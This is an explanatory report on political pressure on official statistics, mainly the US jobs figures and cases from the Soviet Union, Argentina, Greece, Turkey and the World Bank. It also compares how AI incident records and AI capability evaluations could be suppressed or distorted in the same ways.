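# Political pressure on official statistics, AI incident reporting and AI capability evaluations

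## How official statistics, AI incident records and AI evaluations are produced

Official statistics are figures that a public body produces by published methods for general use, such as the inflation rate or the number of people in work. Central banks consult them when setting interest rates, firms use them to plan hiring, and voters judge governments by them, so governments have reasons to want some figures to look better. Some governments have dismissed, prosecuted or silenced the officials responsible for unwelcome figures. The same problem now arises for two newer kinds of public record, AI incident records and capability evaluations. AI incident records list events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Capability evaluations are structured tests of what an AI model can do, including dangerous tasks. In June 2026 the US government told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI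 testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments.

Political pressure can affect an official, a figure or public trust in that figure, and these effects are separate. A statistician can lose her job while the numbers stay accurate, and people can stop believing numbers that nobody has altered. Telling these cases apart is hard without knowing how the numbers are produced.

### The US jobs number, from survey to revision

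On the first Friday of most months, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), an agency within the US Labor Department, announces how many jobs employers added or cut in the previous month. The number comes from a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with some 629,000 worksites, which account for roughly a quarter of US payroll jobs, according to BLS's *CES Frequently Asked Questions*. (The unemployment rate in the same report comes from a survey of about 60,000 households, which the Census Bureau conducts.) Employers report how many people they paid in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. Collection starts on the first business day after the 12th and stops on the Monday before the release, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

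Turning the replies into an estimate takes three steps, which Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, lays out in detail. Within each narrow industry, BLS first takes the establishments that reported both this month and last month, works out how fast their employment grew, and applies that growth to last month's estimated total. It then adds an allowance for businesses that have opened or closed. Finally it removes the regular seasonal pattern, such as the rush of young people into summer work. Before the seasonal step, the sum for one industry is

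E(t) = E(t−1) × R(t) + B(t)

where E is employment, R is this month's employment divided by last month's among the establishments that reported in both, and B is the allowance. Take an invented industry that had 1,000,000 jobs last month, in which the reporting establishments went from 250,000 workers to 250,500. R is 1.002, which gives 1,002,000 jobs. If B is 300, the estimate is 1,002,300.

B is the part that looks most like guesswork. A business that has closed does not answer surveys, and a new one cannot enter the sample until at least a year after it hires its first worker. BLS handles most of this by leaving non-responders out of the growth calculation, in effect assuming that jobs at new businesses roughly replace jobs at closed ones. This has fallen somewhat short in the past, so BLS forecasts the shortfall with a model fitted to about five years of past records. Decker calculates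 that the forecast supplied more than 70 percent of the private-sector job gains in the monthly releases for 2025. BLS publishes the model's contribution every month and the actual values later, so anyone can check how well the model did, though a hostile reader could easily present so large a share as invention.

The first published figure is provisional, and scheduled changes, called revisions, update it as later or fuller data arrive. GAO traced the jobs figure for July 2023 through all its revisions. BLS announced a gain of 187,000 jobs in August 2023, lowered it to 157,000 in September and raised it to 236,000 in October. It then revised the figure to 184,000 in February 2024 and to 148,000 in February 2025. GAO chose July because the size of that month's monthly revision was close to the average for 2023.

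The first two changes come from late replies and recalculated seasonal factors. In 2024, an average of 60.4 percent of participating employers had replied in time for the first estimate and 90.9 percent by the third, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*. For the first estimate, BLS assumes that employers who have not yet replied are faring about as well as those who have, according to its *Revisions to jobs numbers*. If the late replies show that those employers are faring worse, BLS lowers the estimate.

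The two February changes have another cause. The payroll records that employers file with state unemployment insurance systems cover about 97 percent of US jobs. Once a year, in a procedure called benchmarking, BLS replaces its jobs estimate for the previous March with the count from these records and spreads the difference over the eleven months before. The records are also published every quarter, so outside analysts can estimate the correction months before BLS makes it.

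Large revisions are almost inevitable because the headline jobs figure is a small difference between two very large totals. Decker finds that from 2020 to 2025, the average change between the first and third estimates was 0.065 percent of private employment. On a private payroll of about 135 million, that is nearly 90,000 jobs, or half of a decent month's gain. Sampling alone gives the monthly change a margin of error of about 130,000 at the 90 percent confidence level. All five figures for July 2023 fit well within that margin.

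The data are still less accurate than they were. Decker's average for 2015 to 2019 was 0.028 percent, less than half as much, and in recent years the monthly revisions have tended to be downward. The benchmark revision for March 2025 was the largest since 2009. The model for new and closed businesses caused only 14 percent of it, which suggests that the survey itself has become less accurate, and GAO reports that only about 27 percent of the employers BLS selected for its sample agreed to take part in 2024. Complaints that the jobs number had become less reliable therefore had some merit, but the evidence for them concerns response rates and gives no reason to suspect tampering. Decker still rates the survey as highly accurate, noting that its annual revisions since 2004 have averaged 0.3 percent of employment, compared with 0.7 percent for GDP.

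The head of the agency has very little to do with any of these steps. The commissioner is the only political appointee at BLS and doesn't see the data until they are finished, two days before publication, writes Rugaber, an economics reporter at the Associated Press. In Treasury & Risk's *Changes Don't Come Easy to the BLS* (2025), former commissioners similarly said that they were barely involved in compiling the numbers and briefed the White House economic team the day before a major release. They could affect how the numbers were presented. For example, Erica Groshen, commissioner from 2013 to 2017, had the press release call attention to the combined revision for the previous two months. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Erika McEntarfer in August 2025 over figures he called "rigged", as the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* recounts, but she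 had not collected or computed them.

### Professional independence

Statisticians use the term "professional independence" for the freedom of those who produce figures to choose methods, wording and release dates without political direction. A professionally independent agency can still have ties to government. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), for example, is publicly funded, and the president nominates its head.

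The founding international text is the *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, ten principles that the UN Statistical Commission adopted in 1994 and the General Assembly endorsed in 2014. Under Principle 2, the most important here, agencies must decide on methods "according to strictly professional considerations" to keep the public's trust. Principle 4 entitles them to comment when others misread or misuse their figures. The word "independence" appears only in the preamble to the General Assembly's 2014 version, which also states that the principles need legal guarantees and respect "at all political levels".

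US rules are more specific. In *Statistical Policy Directive No. 1* (2014), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) says a statistical agency must be able to decide for itself what to collect, which methods to use, when to publish and whom to hire. Agencies must also avoid even the appearance of manipulation. Congress then wrote the directive's main duties into law in the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act). The act requires statistical agencies to produce relevant and timely information, work credibly and accurately, remain objective, and protect the confidentiality of the people and firms that respond to them. It also requires their parent departments to support them in these duties.

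OMB's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), known in the field as the Trust Regulation, sets out the detailed rules for sixteen named bodies, including BLS and the Census Bureau. Each body decides what it publishes, what the publication contains and when it appears. Its parent department may not require clearance of the content. Each body must post a calendar of its regular releases before the year begins and publicly explain any change of date. It must also publish "without limitation or selection to promote a particular policy position". Inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, are to review compliance at least every three years, starting no earlier than 10 December 2026.

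CAISI is not one of the sixteen bodies covered by the Trust Regulation. Like the rest of the Commerce Department, it was protected by a scientific integrity policy. In August 2026 the department removed the policy's passage saying that findings were not to be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes", according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026). *The Sentence That Used to Protect American Statistics*, from the economist Justin Wolfers's newsletter Platypus Economics, treats the deletion as permission to suppress uncomfortable numbers at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, but does not claim that anyone has falsified them. The argument goes too far for those two agencies, because the Trust Regulation still binds them. The deletion probably matters more for bodies the regulation never covered,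 such as CAISI, although CAISI received the order to stop publishing two months earlier, when the passage was still in the policy.

### How AI incident records and capability evaluations differ

An incident record begins when someone reports that an AI system has caused harm or nearly caused it. The report often comes from a journalist, and sometimes from a company that must report by law. An editor or official then decides whether the event fits the definition in use, merges duplicate accounts, sorts the event by type of system and type of harm, and publishes an entry. Definitions vary between databases and between laws, and careful editors can disagree about whether a chatbot's bad advice caused the harm that followed.

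The main weakness of AI incident databases is that nobody knows how many incidents occur. The number of entries depends on both the number of incidents and the reporting rate, the share of incidents that are recorded. Two hundred entries could represent 400 incidents at a reporting rate of 50 percent or 4,000 at 5 percent, and entries could double from one year to the next solely because journalists covered more of the incidents. Incident databases have no equivalent of the list of nearly every job in the country that BLS uses to correct its sample each year.

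A capability evaluation is more like a laboratory test. The testers get access to a model and choose tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. They give the model instructions, tools and a limit on time or attempts, then score the results and compare them with those of earlier models or human experts. The results depend heavily on the testers' effort. A capable model will score badly with poor tools or too few attempts, so a result is better read as a lower bound on the model's ability than as an upper bound.

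The testers' main weakness is access to models. Anyone can pay to use a model that is on sale, but testers need the company's agreement to use an unreleased model or a version without its safety filters, and the company may set terms on what they can publish. If one AI developer refuses access, testers may be unable to evaluate the most important model, whereas the jobs survey's estimate barely changes when one employer doesn't respond.

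AI evaluations usually have no release calendar, so if an evaluator finishes a report and shelves it, outsiders may never learn that it existed. Official statistics do have a calendar, so when the US federal shutdown in the autumn of 2025 delayed the September jobs report until 20 November, people who follow the economy knew that it was missing.

Some evaluation results should stay private, because a full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen or break into a network could serve as instructions. Statistical offices also withhold data. BLS drops a detailed series when the sample becomes too small, or when a few employers dominate it so heavily that a reader could work out their figures. But it follows published standards and posts a list of the series it has changed. If an evaluator has no comparable rule, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it withheld a result for security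 or political reasons.

### Where pressure can enter

Each of the three chains has the same seven weak points.

| Point | Official statistics | AI incident records | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Dismissing the head or cutting statisticians | Removing the people who vet reports | Removing testers or their director |
| Budget | Smaller samples, fewer follow-up calls | Fewer events found and checked | Fewer models tested, fewer attempts per task |
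| Definitions | Changing who counts as unemployed | Narrowing what counts as harm | Changing which abilities count as dangerous |
| Collection | Dropping questions or whole surveys | Weakening the duty to report | Refusing or restricting access to a model |
| Calculation | Changing weights or seasonal factors | Reclassifying or merging events | Using weak tools, discarding awkward runs |
| Release | Delay, or burying a figure | Publishing totals without cases, or nothing | Withholding a report |
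| Public attack | Calling the figures rigged | Calling the record biased | Calling the testers partisan or incompetent |

Calculation attracts the most suspicion, but for the jobs number it is probably the hardest stage to interfere with, because many career staff handle the data, the method is public, and the insurance records would expose a large discrepancy within about a year. Staff and budget are easier targets. In an interview quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, McEntarfer recalled that officials from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, told her they wanted to fire statisticians and replace them with AI, but could not explain how that would work. Budget cuts make a number noisier without making it false. Census and BLS officials told GAO that funding constraints might delay an online reply option that they hope will raise response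 rates to the household survey. Fewer replies make estimates less reliable, and in the employer survey they can also lead to bigger revisions, which politicians can then attack.

Interference with the figures themselves takes two main forms. Alteration means publishing a figure that differs from what the proper method gives, as Argentina's statistics office did when it understated inflation from 2007. Suppression means withholding a figure, delaying it or ceasing to collect it. Platypus Economics gives the example of Venezuela's government, which stopped publishing inflation data during the country's economic crisis. Outsiders can test an altered figure against an independent measurement, but when a figure is suppressed they have nothing to test and will notice the gap only if they were expecting a number.

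Suppression can also be selective or total. Selective publication, which means releasing or withholding results depending on whether they are favorable, can mislead readers even when every published figure is true. A blanket halt does not bias the figures already published, but readers learn nothing new. If an evaluator has no release calendar, outsiders may need leaks or official testimony to tell which is happening.

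## Case histories: officials removed or prosecuted over their figures

### The Soviet census of 1937

The Soviet government suppressed and altered its population figures after the census of 6 January 1937. Enumerators had counted about 162 million people, 15 million more than at the previous census in 1926 but far fewer than the leadership had led the country to expect. Stalin had told a party congress in January 1934 that the population was already 168 million, and in 1935 he said it was growing by about three million a year. Much of the gap came from the famine of 1932–33, which killed millions and which the government denied. More than half of adults also told the census that they were religious believers, after nearly two decades of official atheism.

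The secret police arrested the statisticians in charge, including Olimpiy Kvitkin, who had run the count, and Ivan Kraval, who headed the statistical administration. The state later executed both men. In September 1937 the government annulled the census by decree, saying its organisers had grossly violated the basic principles of statistics. Newspapers claimed that enemies of the people had undercounted on purpose. Every census misses some people, but demographers who studied the returns half a century later judged the undercount to be small.

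A replacement census in January 1939 left out the question on religion and gave a total population of 170.6 million. Historians consider this figure inflated, partly through deliberate padding. The 1937 results stayed secret until scholars published them from the archives around 1990.

### The US Bureau of Labor Statistics in 1971

President Richard Nixon's quarrel with BLS began with testimony to Congress by Harold Goldstein, the assistant commissioner who explained the job figures. Unemployment had fallen from 6.2 percent to 5.6 percent in June 1971, and Goldstein said he could not yet tell how much of the drop was real and how much was "the result of statistical factors" (quoted in the Miller Center's *President Nixon on Jews in the government*).

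Goldstein had good reason to be cautious. The seasonal adjustment for June subtracts the students who would normally be looking for summer work. In 1971 the survey week ended on 12 June, the earliest date possible, before many students had started looking, so the adjustment probably subtracted too many. The celebrated drop does not appear in the series that BLS publishes today, which uses seasonal factors recalculated from later data and puts unemployment at 5.9 percent in both May and June 1971.

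Nixon read about the bureau's caution in the Washington Star on 2 July, Slate reports. Charles Colson, the White House counsel, had aides telephone BLS posing as Time magazine reporters to find out who was responsible, and everyone they reached named Goldstein. Nixon recounted this to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, the next day, according to a transcript in University of Virginia Press' *Richard Nixon and H. R. “Bob” Haldeman on 3 July 1971*. He had asked Colson whether the staff were "all Jews", and he wanted Fred Malek, the White House personnel chief, to look into it. On 27 July Malek reported that 13 of the bureau's 35 top officials were Jewish, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GOP Official Drew Up List on Jews*.

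Malek then recommended transferring five of the thirteen. The St. Louis Jewish Light's *Malek apology questioned* recounts that in September he told Haldeman that Goldstein would be reassigned and that two colleagues, Peter Henle and Leon Greenberg, would be transferred. According to Government Executive's *Nixon's BLS Purge* (2007), he also planned to effectively demote a deputy with a Jewish-sounding surname. The Labor Department could reassign career staff under its ordinary powers without dismissing anyone, and it presented the changes as a reorganisation. Earlier that year the department had ended the briefings at which BLS staff explained the monthly figures to reporters, and Congress responded by holding its own monthly hearings.

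It is less clear whether Nixon forced out the commissioner, Geoffrey Moore. Malek later said "we fired the commissioner", in an account quoted in Slate's *Malek Talks* (2011), and that the White House had recruited Julius Shiskin to replace him. But Moore stayed in office until January 1973, a year and a half after the quarrel, according to the editors' notes in University of Virginia Press' *Richard Nixon and Charles W. “Chuck” Colson on 3 July 1971*. If Nixon forced him out, the delay makes it hard to say that the June figure was the reason.

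The public learned of the list in 1988, when reporters found Malek's memo in the archives of Nixon's presidency. Malek resigned as deputy chairman of the Republican National Committee. He said he had taken no part in moving anyone and would have refused if asked, which is hard to reconcile with the September memo, released years later. Goldstein and Henle said they bore him no grudge. JTA writes that Nixon had been convinced Jewish staff were adjusting the employment statistics to hurt him. No evidence has emerged that anyone at BLS changed a number to hurt him or, after the transfers, to please him.

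### Argentina's price index in 2007 and 2026

Graciela Bevacqua ran the consumer price index at Argentina's statistics institute, INDEC. During 2006 Guillermo Moreno, the secretary for domestic trade, pressed her to make changes that would lower the result and to name the shops where INDEC collected prices, though the statistics law kept those names confidential. She refused. At the end of January 2007, just before that month's index came out, the government replaced her with an official close to Moreno. The new management published a lower figure than the staff's method gave, and went on understating inflation for years.

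The government again used an ordinary legal power, that of appointment, but this did not let it control the economists outside INDEC who had begun to publish their own estimates. In 2011 Moreno fined several private consultancies 500,000 pesos each, then about $125,000, under a consumer-protection law against misleading commercial information. The government said the private indices lacked scientific rigour and misled the public. Bevacqua, who had set up her own index, was among those fined. Opposition members of Congress, relying on parliamentary immunity, then began to announce the average of the private estimates. Courts later overturned the fines.

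The IMF reprimanded Argentina over its figures in 2013, but Argentina did not officially admit the problem until after a change of government. In January 2016 the new administration declared a statistical emergency, suspended the index and warned users to treat the figures for 2007 to 2015 with caution. A federal court convicted Moreno in 2024 over the interference and gave him a suspended prison sentence. Bevacqua returned to INDEC as technical director in December 2015 but left about two months later, after a dispute over how long the new index would take.

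Timing was also the issue when INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned on 2 February 2026. INDEC was due to introduce a revised price index on 10 February, replacing spending weights from 2004 with weights from a 2017–2018 household survey. Within hours of the resignation, the economy minister, Luis Caputo, postponed the change until "the disinflation process is consolidated" and set no new date, according to MercoPress (2026). The government then promoted INDEC's technical director, Pedro Lines, to head the institute.

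Lavagna did not publicly blame the postponement for his departure, saying it was "time to take on new projects and challenges" (Otaola, 2026, *Tension over inflationary data casts shadow over Argentine financial market*). Caputo attributed the departure to a disagreement over the date, but called it friendly and insisted that there was "nothing to hide" (Buenos Aires Times, 2026, *Government denies interference after INDEC chief’s departure*). An INDEC employee told the Buenos Aires Herald that it felt like 2007 again (*Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index*). The American Statistical Association called the delay interference in its *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026), noting that the new method had been ready for more than a year and that INDEC had announced the release date months ahead.

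Caputo said in his defence that the new index would make virtually no difference. If so, the government had little reason to wait for inflation to fall before using it. A draft resolution in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies (2026) quotes him as saying that in May, when inflation was 1.5 percent, the government could expect to be in a better position by January. But he said a political attack had since affected inflation and the country's borrowing costs. On that account, the release date depended on inflation, which professional independence is meant to prevent.

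As of February 2026 INDEC was applying a published method, though an outdated one, and anyone could see which weights it used. The government had delayed a better measurement, and the official who wanted to introduce it had left. The comparison with 2007 goes too far if it means that INDEC was again inventing numbers. Annual inflation had fallen from 211.4 percent in 2023 to 31.5 percent in 2025, and a change of weights could not account for a fall that large.

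### Greece and the deficit of 2009

Greek prosecutors pursued Andreas Georgiou for correcting false deficit figures. Before its debt crisis, Greece had reported deficits that were far too low. In August 2010 Georgiou, an IMF economist, became head of ELSTAT, a new statistics agency with legal independence. That November he sent Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, revised accounts that put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 percent of GDP (bankingnews.gr, *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα*, 2026), up from the 13.6 percent estimate published in April. Eurostat accepted the new figures without the reservations it had attached to earlier Greek data. Greek governments kept using the revised figures throughout the prosecutions, as the International Statistical Institute pointed out in a statement (ISI 2023).

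Politicians on the left and right accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify austerity. Xafa (2025), in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*, attributes the charge to circles in the centre-right New Democracy party and quotes Alexis Tsipras, leader of the left-wing Syriza, asking before his election why ELSTAT had inflated the deficit. Xafa, a former IMF official who openly supports Georgiou, argues that both parties wanted to blame the crisis on a plot with foreign lenders instead of on the policies that had bankrupted the country. Even without her account of their motives, the accusation looks weak, because Greece agreed to its first bailout in May 2010, three months before Georgiou took office and six months before he reported the revised deficit.

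The courts dealt with three sets of charges, with different outcomes. The most serious charge was that he had falsified the deficit and harmed the state. Judges repeatedly cleared him of it, but the Supreme Court reopened the case. In 2019, an appeals council cleared him for the third time.

The second set of charges concerned his duties as head of the agency. Prosecutors accused him of keeping his IMF post for some months after he joined ELSTAT, failing to convene its board, and sending the revised figures to Eurostat without the board's approval. A lower court acquitted him on every count in December 2016 (Greek Reporter, *Former ELSTAT Chief Georgiou Acquitted for Criminal Breach of Duty*, 2016). But another court retried him and in 2017 convicted him of failing to put the figures to the board, giving him a two-year suspended sentence. Georgiou replied that "in Europe we do not put statistical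 results up for voting", according to the statistics magazine Significance. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018.

A former ELSTAT official also sued Georgiou for slander. In 2017 a court found him liable for "simple slander", which in Greek law means making true statements that damage someone's reputation. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2021. The Supreme Court annulled the appeal ruling in May 2023, as Amstat News' *Greek Government Withdraws Challenge, Removing Obstacle for Georgiou* (2023) reports.

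Georgiou's conviction over the board vote depended on the meaning of the European Statistics Code of Practice, which gives the heads of national statistical offices "sole responsibility" for methods and for the content and timing of releases. He had asked the Greek courts to refer the question of what this rule meant to the EU's Court of Justice, but they did not. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial. In IOL's *Greek statistician Andreas Georgiou the Galileo Galilei of statistics is vindicated*, he described the Greek courts' refusal to refer the question as the heart of the ruling. The ruling concerned the fairness of the trial, so the court did not need to decide whether the deficit figure was right.

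The Greek government challenged the judgment in June 2023 and dropped the challenge in July. Georgiou asked for his case to be reopened, and the Greek Supreme Court agreed. ISI (2025) welcomed the decision. At a hearing in September 2025, a deputy prosecutor of the court conceded that the judges who convicted Georgiou had misread the Code of Practice, and proposed annulling the conviction. The court annulled it in 2026, according to *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (Il Sole 24 Ore, 14 September 2026).

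Throughout, Greek governments declined to defend him in public, citing the separation of powers and their practice of not commenting on pending cases. This reason was partly valid, because investigating judges and the Supreme Court had kept the case going and no minister could lawfully have ordered them to stop. But ministers could have said the figures were right, since the government was reporting those figures to Brussels every year.

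### Turkey's statistics office

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan removed Sait Erdal Dinçer as head of the Turkish Statistical Institute (TurkStat) on 29 January 2022, by a decree in the official gazette, eleven months after appointing him. Earlier that month Dinçer had published an inflation rate of 36.1 percent for 2021, the highest in 19 years. The government gave no reason, and the presidential system introduced in 2018 allowed Erdoğan to replace agency heads at will. Dinçer was TurkStat's fourth head in five years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Latest front in data integrity*. Erdoğan had also dismissed three central bank governors since July 2019.

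Opposition politicians said that prices had risen at least twice as fast as Dinçer's figure showed, Dawn reported. Erdoğan reportedly complained in private that TurkStat was making the economy look worse than it was. That complaint is second-hand, but it is the main evidence that he dismissed Dinçer for publishing an unwelcome number, and the timing of the dismissal fits that explanation.

Shortly before his dismissal, Dinçer defended the figures in a newspaper interview, saying that hundreds of his colleagues worked on the index and would not keep quiet if he published a rate different from the one they had found. He is still hard to present as a hero, because in 2021 TurkStat, which he led for most of that year, filed a criminal complaint against ENAG, a group of academics who were publishing a much higher inflation estimate.

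His successor, Erhan Çetinkaya, came from the banking regulator, where he had been vice chairman since 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Turkey Replaces TurkStat Chief as Reliability Debate Spills Over* (2022). Official inflation kept rising under him and passed 80 percent later in 2022. That rise is weak evidence that the figures were accurate, since true inflation could have been higher still. In mid-2022 TurkStat stopped publishing the average prices of individual goods, which outsiders had used to check the index. No official inquiry has examined the dismissal or the figures.

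### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

World Bank staff came under pressure from their own managers over *Doing Business*, an annual ranking of some 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Although it was not a national statistic, governments had similar reasons to care about the result, because they set themselves targets in it and advertised their gains.

In the autumn of 2017, the World Bank's draft Doing Business ranking put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. The Bank was then asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressed the staff to find ways to improve China's position. The staff considered adding Hong Kong's results to the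 mainland's, but instead changed China's data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and the Bank published a rank of 78th. The investigators also found improper changes in the 2020 edition that favoured Saudi Arabia.

Georgieva, who by 2021 headed the IMF, rejected the findings about her. The IMF's board reviewed them and kept her in office, saying the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly. The dispute is over who asked for what. The Bank had already recalculated the ranking in December 2020 and put China back at 85th.

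The staff changed China's data, so no official lost a job for refusing to. Some staff told the investigators that they had feared retaliation. The matter came to light because employees reported irregularities internally in June 2020, nearly three years after the altered ranking came out. The Bank suspended the series that August and ended it in September 2021, citing the irregularities and the ethical questions the investigation had raised.

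### What the cases have in common

In an interview quoted by Conversable Economist, Erika McEntarfer, the BLS commissioner whom President Trump dismissed in 2025, named Argentina and Greece as countries that fired their chief statisticians. The two cases differ, however. Argentina removed the head of its price index and then published false figures, while Georgiou served his full five-year term in Greece, and his figures were sound before, during and after the prosecutions.

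| Case | The official | The figure | Years until exposure or redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1937 | Arrested and executed | Suppressed, then replaced by an inflated count | About 53 |
| United States, 1971 | Reassigned | Unaltered | 17 |
| Argentina, 2007 | Removed, later fined | Altered | 9 |
| Greece, 2010 | Prosecuted | Corrected, and sound since | 16 |
| Turkey, 2022 | Dismissed | Disputed | Unresolved |
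| World Bank, 2017 | None removed | Altered | About 3 |

*The last column counts from the unwelcome figure to the release of the Soviet results, the discovery of Malek's memo, Argentina's official warning, the annulment of Georgiou's conviction and the World Bank's correction.*

Punishing an official is therefore weak evidence about whether the figures are sound. In the five cases where an official was punished, the figures became false in two and stayed sound in two, and the Turkish case is unresolved. In the sixth case, the figures became false without anyone being removed. A better sign may be whether control of the calculation changed hands. Moreno's allies took over the unit that computed Argentina's index, whereas in 1971 the White House moved people who explained the numbers but largely left alone the staff and method that produced them. Six cases are far too few to establish this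 explanation.

Governments mostly gave reasons that sounded technical or procedural. Soviet officials cited violations of statistical science, the US Labor Department cited a reorganisation, Argentina's trade secretary cited a lack of rigour, and Greek prosecutors cited a missing board vote. Such complaints are sometimes true. Censuses do undercount, price baskets do go out of date, and the US jobs survey has become less accurate, so a government that wants to remove a statistician can usually find a real defect to cite. A useful test is whether the proposed remedy would fix the defect. For example, executing census-takers does not correct an undercount, nor does keeping the 2004 weights update a price index.

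### What case histories cannot show

These cases are known because someone exposed them, and exposure often required an accident or a change of government. Nixon recorded his own conversations, and his archive later opened to reporters. Soviet archives opened as the state collapsed, and Argentina's government lost an election. Without such an event, an altered figure may stay in the record indefinitely, so a list of famous cases will leave out the countries that conceal interference best.

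Quiet compliance is even harder to find, because a statistician who refuses to change a number may end up in court or in the newspapers, while one who agrees keeps the job and leaves little trace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments press 100 statisticians to change a figure, and that 20 refuse and 80 comply. If half of the refusals but only one in ten of the alterations become public, the historical record will contain ten refusals and eight alterations. A reader would conclude that most statisticians resist, when four in five gave in. The alterations in the *Doing Business* affair would have stayed hidden if employees had not reported them.

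The published cases may also be biased in the other direction, making agencies look more fragile than they are, because nobody writes a case history when a minister pressures a statistician, is refused and drops the matter. Heads of statistical offices also leave for ordinary reasons, such as retirement or budget disputes with ministers, but there is no count of these departures to compare with the suspicious ones. Four chiefs in five years at TurkStat looks like political pressure, but judging how unusual it is would require turnover rates for comparable agencies in countries where nobody suspects interference.

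Punishing one official can also influence others. The statisticians who prepared the 1939 Soviet census knew what had happened to their predecessors, and no one had to threaten them individually. Where the pressure is milder, a successor might choose the more flattering of two defensible methods or put off an awkward revision. An order to change a number can survive in an archive, but a choice like this may leave no record, and the official may sincerely regard it as technical.

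## Case record: United States statistical agencies since August 2025

In August 2025 President Trump accused federal statisticians of faking jobs figures to hurt him, and in November 2026 he made the same accusation about economic growth figures. Nobody has produced evidence for either accusation. Since January 2025 his administration has also cut the staff of the education statistics centre by almost 90%, stopped a monthly report on immigration enforcement, and told the Census Bureau which methods it may use to protect people's privacy. These measures have reduced what the public can find out more than the accusations have, though they attracted less attention.

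### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

The White House knew about the weak jobs report a day before its release. McEntarfer recalled in a speech, covered by Treasury & Risk, that she briefed the president's Council of Economic Advisers on Thursday 31 July 2025. The advisers asked when such revisions had last happened and whether small businesses accounted for most of them. She said they had last happened early in the pandemic and that the weakness was broad-based. At 8 a.m. on Friday she told Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer that employers who replied late had reported unusually weak job growth. She said this can be an early sign of recession, but that other labour data were holding up.

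Half an hour later BLS announced that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimate of May's gain from 144,000 to 19,000 and of June's from 147,000 to 14,000, a combined reduction of 258,000. Monthly job growth averaged 35,000 over the three months, the worst since the pandemic, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data* (2025). Chavez-DeRemer said on television that the revisions were unexpected but mostly in education and seasonal work. At about 2 p.m. Trump posted that he had ordered McEntarfer's dismissal, and he later wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED" to make him and Republicans look bad. Chavez-DeRemer then endorsed his decision.

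McEntarfer learned of her dismissal from a reporter, then found a two-sentence email from the White House that gave no reason. The Senate had confirmed her in January 2024 by 86 votes to 8, and JD Vance, now the vice president, had voted in favour. Her predecessor William Beach, whom Trump appointed in his first term, called the dismissal "totally groundless". According to Talking Points Memo, a study co-written by Erica Groshen, another former commissioner, estimates that the resulting uncertainty cost US industrial production about $20 billion.

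### Testing the charge of rigging

The accusation draws on a partly valid complaint about data quality. GAO found that between 2015 and 2025 response rates fell from 87 to 69 percent in the household survey and from 62 to 42 percent in the employer survey. BLS also overstated employment two years running. After counting the insurance records, it lowered its total for March 2024 by 0.4 percent and its total for March 2025 by 0.5 percent. In September 2025 it published a preliminary estimate of the second correction, a cut of 911,000 jobs. Vance then wrote that it was "difficult to overstate how useless BLS data had become", according to Quartz's *The U.S's chief statistics agency finds itself in hot water* (2025). Both corrections applied mostly to President Biden's time in office. A suspicious reader could conclude that BLS had inflated job figures to help a Democratic president until after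 the 2024 election and had then worked against his successor.

BLS had also told the public too little about the effects of non-response. Each year it calculated how far missing replies had distorted the employment total, but it did not publish the results. Officials told GAO that they had trouble matching survey replies to the insurance records and that readers might draw the wrong conclusions. GAO recommended that BLS publish a summary assessment, and BLS agreed.

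But the order of events does not fit a bias towards Democrats. In August 2024, during the presidential campaign, BLS published its largest preliminary benchmark cut since 2009. Four days before the election, it announced a gain of only 12,000 jobs for October. Diana Furchtgott-Roth, who held senior posts under Reagan, both Bushes and Trump, told Bloomberg that a bureau manipulating data to help Biden would have picked a higher number. In 2025, the first estimates for May and June were too high, which made Trump's economy look better for several weeks. The figures did not improve after McEntarfer left. In early September, BLS lowered its June estimate again, to a loss of 13,000 jobs, and days later it announced the cut of 911,000 jobs.

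The revision was also small relative to total payroll employment, and its size is not evidence of tampering. A cut of 258,000 over two months averages 129,000 a month, or about 0.08 percent of some 160 million payroll jobs. BLS aims to keep revisions within 0.1 percentage points in ten months out of twelve, and GAO found that it met this goal every year from fiscal 2022 to 2025. The comparison is rough, because BLS applies the goal to figures before seasonal adjustment. The goal is also not demanding. It allows a revision of about 160,000 jobs, more than employers add in many months, so BLS can meet it and still report healthy growth that it later revises away.

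BLS attributed most of the change to state and local education jobs. Seasonal adjustment of these jobs had substantially raised the June figure, and fuller data removed most of the increase. School employment falls every summer, and the adjustment adds back the usual loss. If the early replies show fewer departures than usual, the adjusted figure shows a gain that may disappear when the remaining schools report.

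The White House later changed its accusation from rigging to incompetence. Its spokeswoman Taylor Rogers said that the previous leadership "did not take any action" to raise response rates or modernise data collection. Her claim is wrong. GAO reports that BLS and the Census Bureau began developing an online reply option for the household survey in fiscal 2023 and plan to introduce it in 2027.

### BLS after McEntarfer

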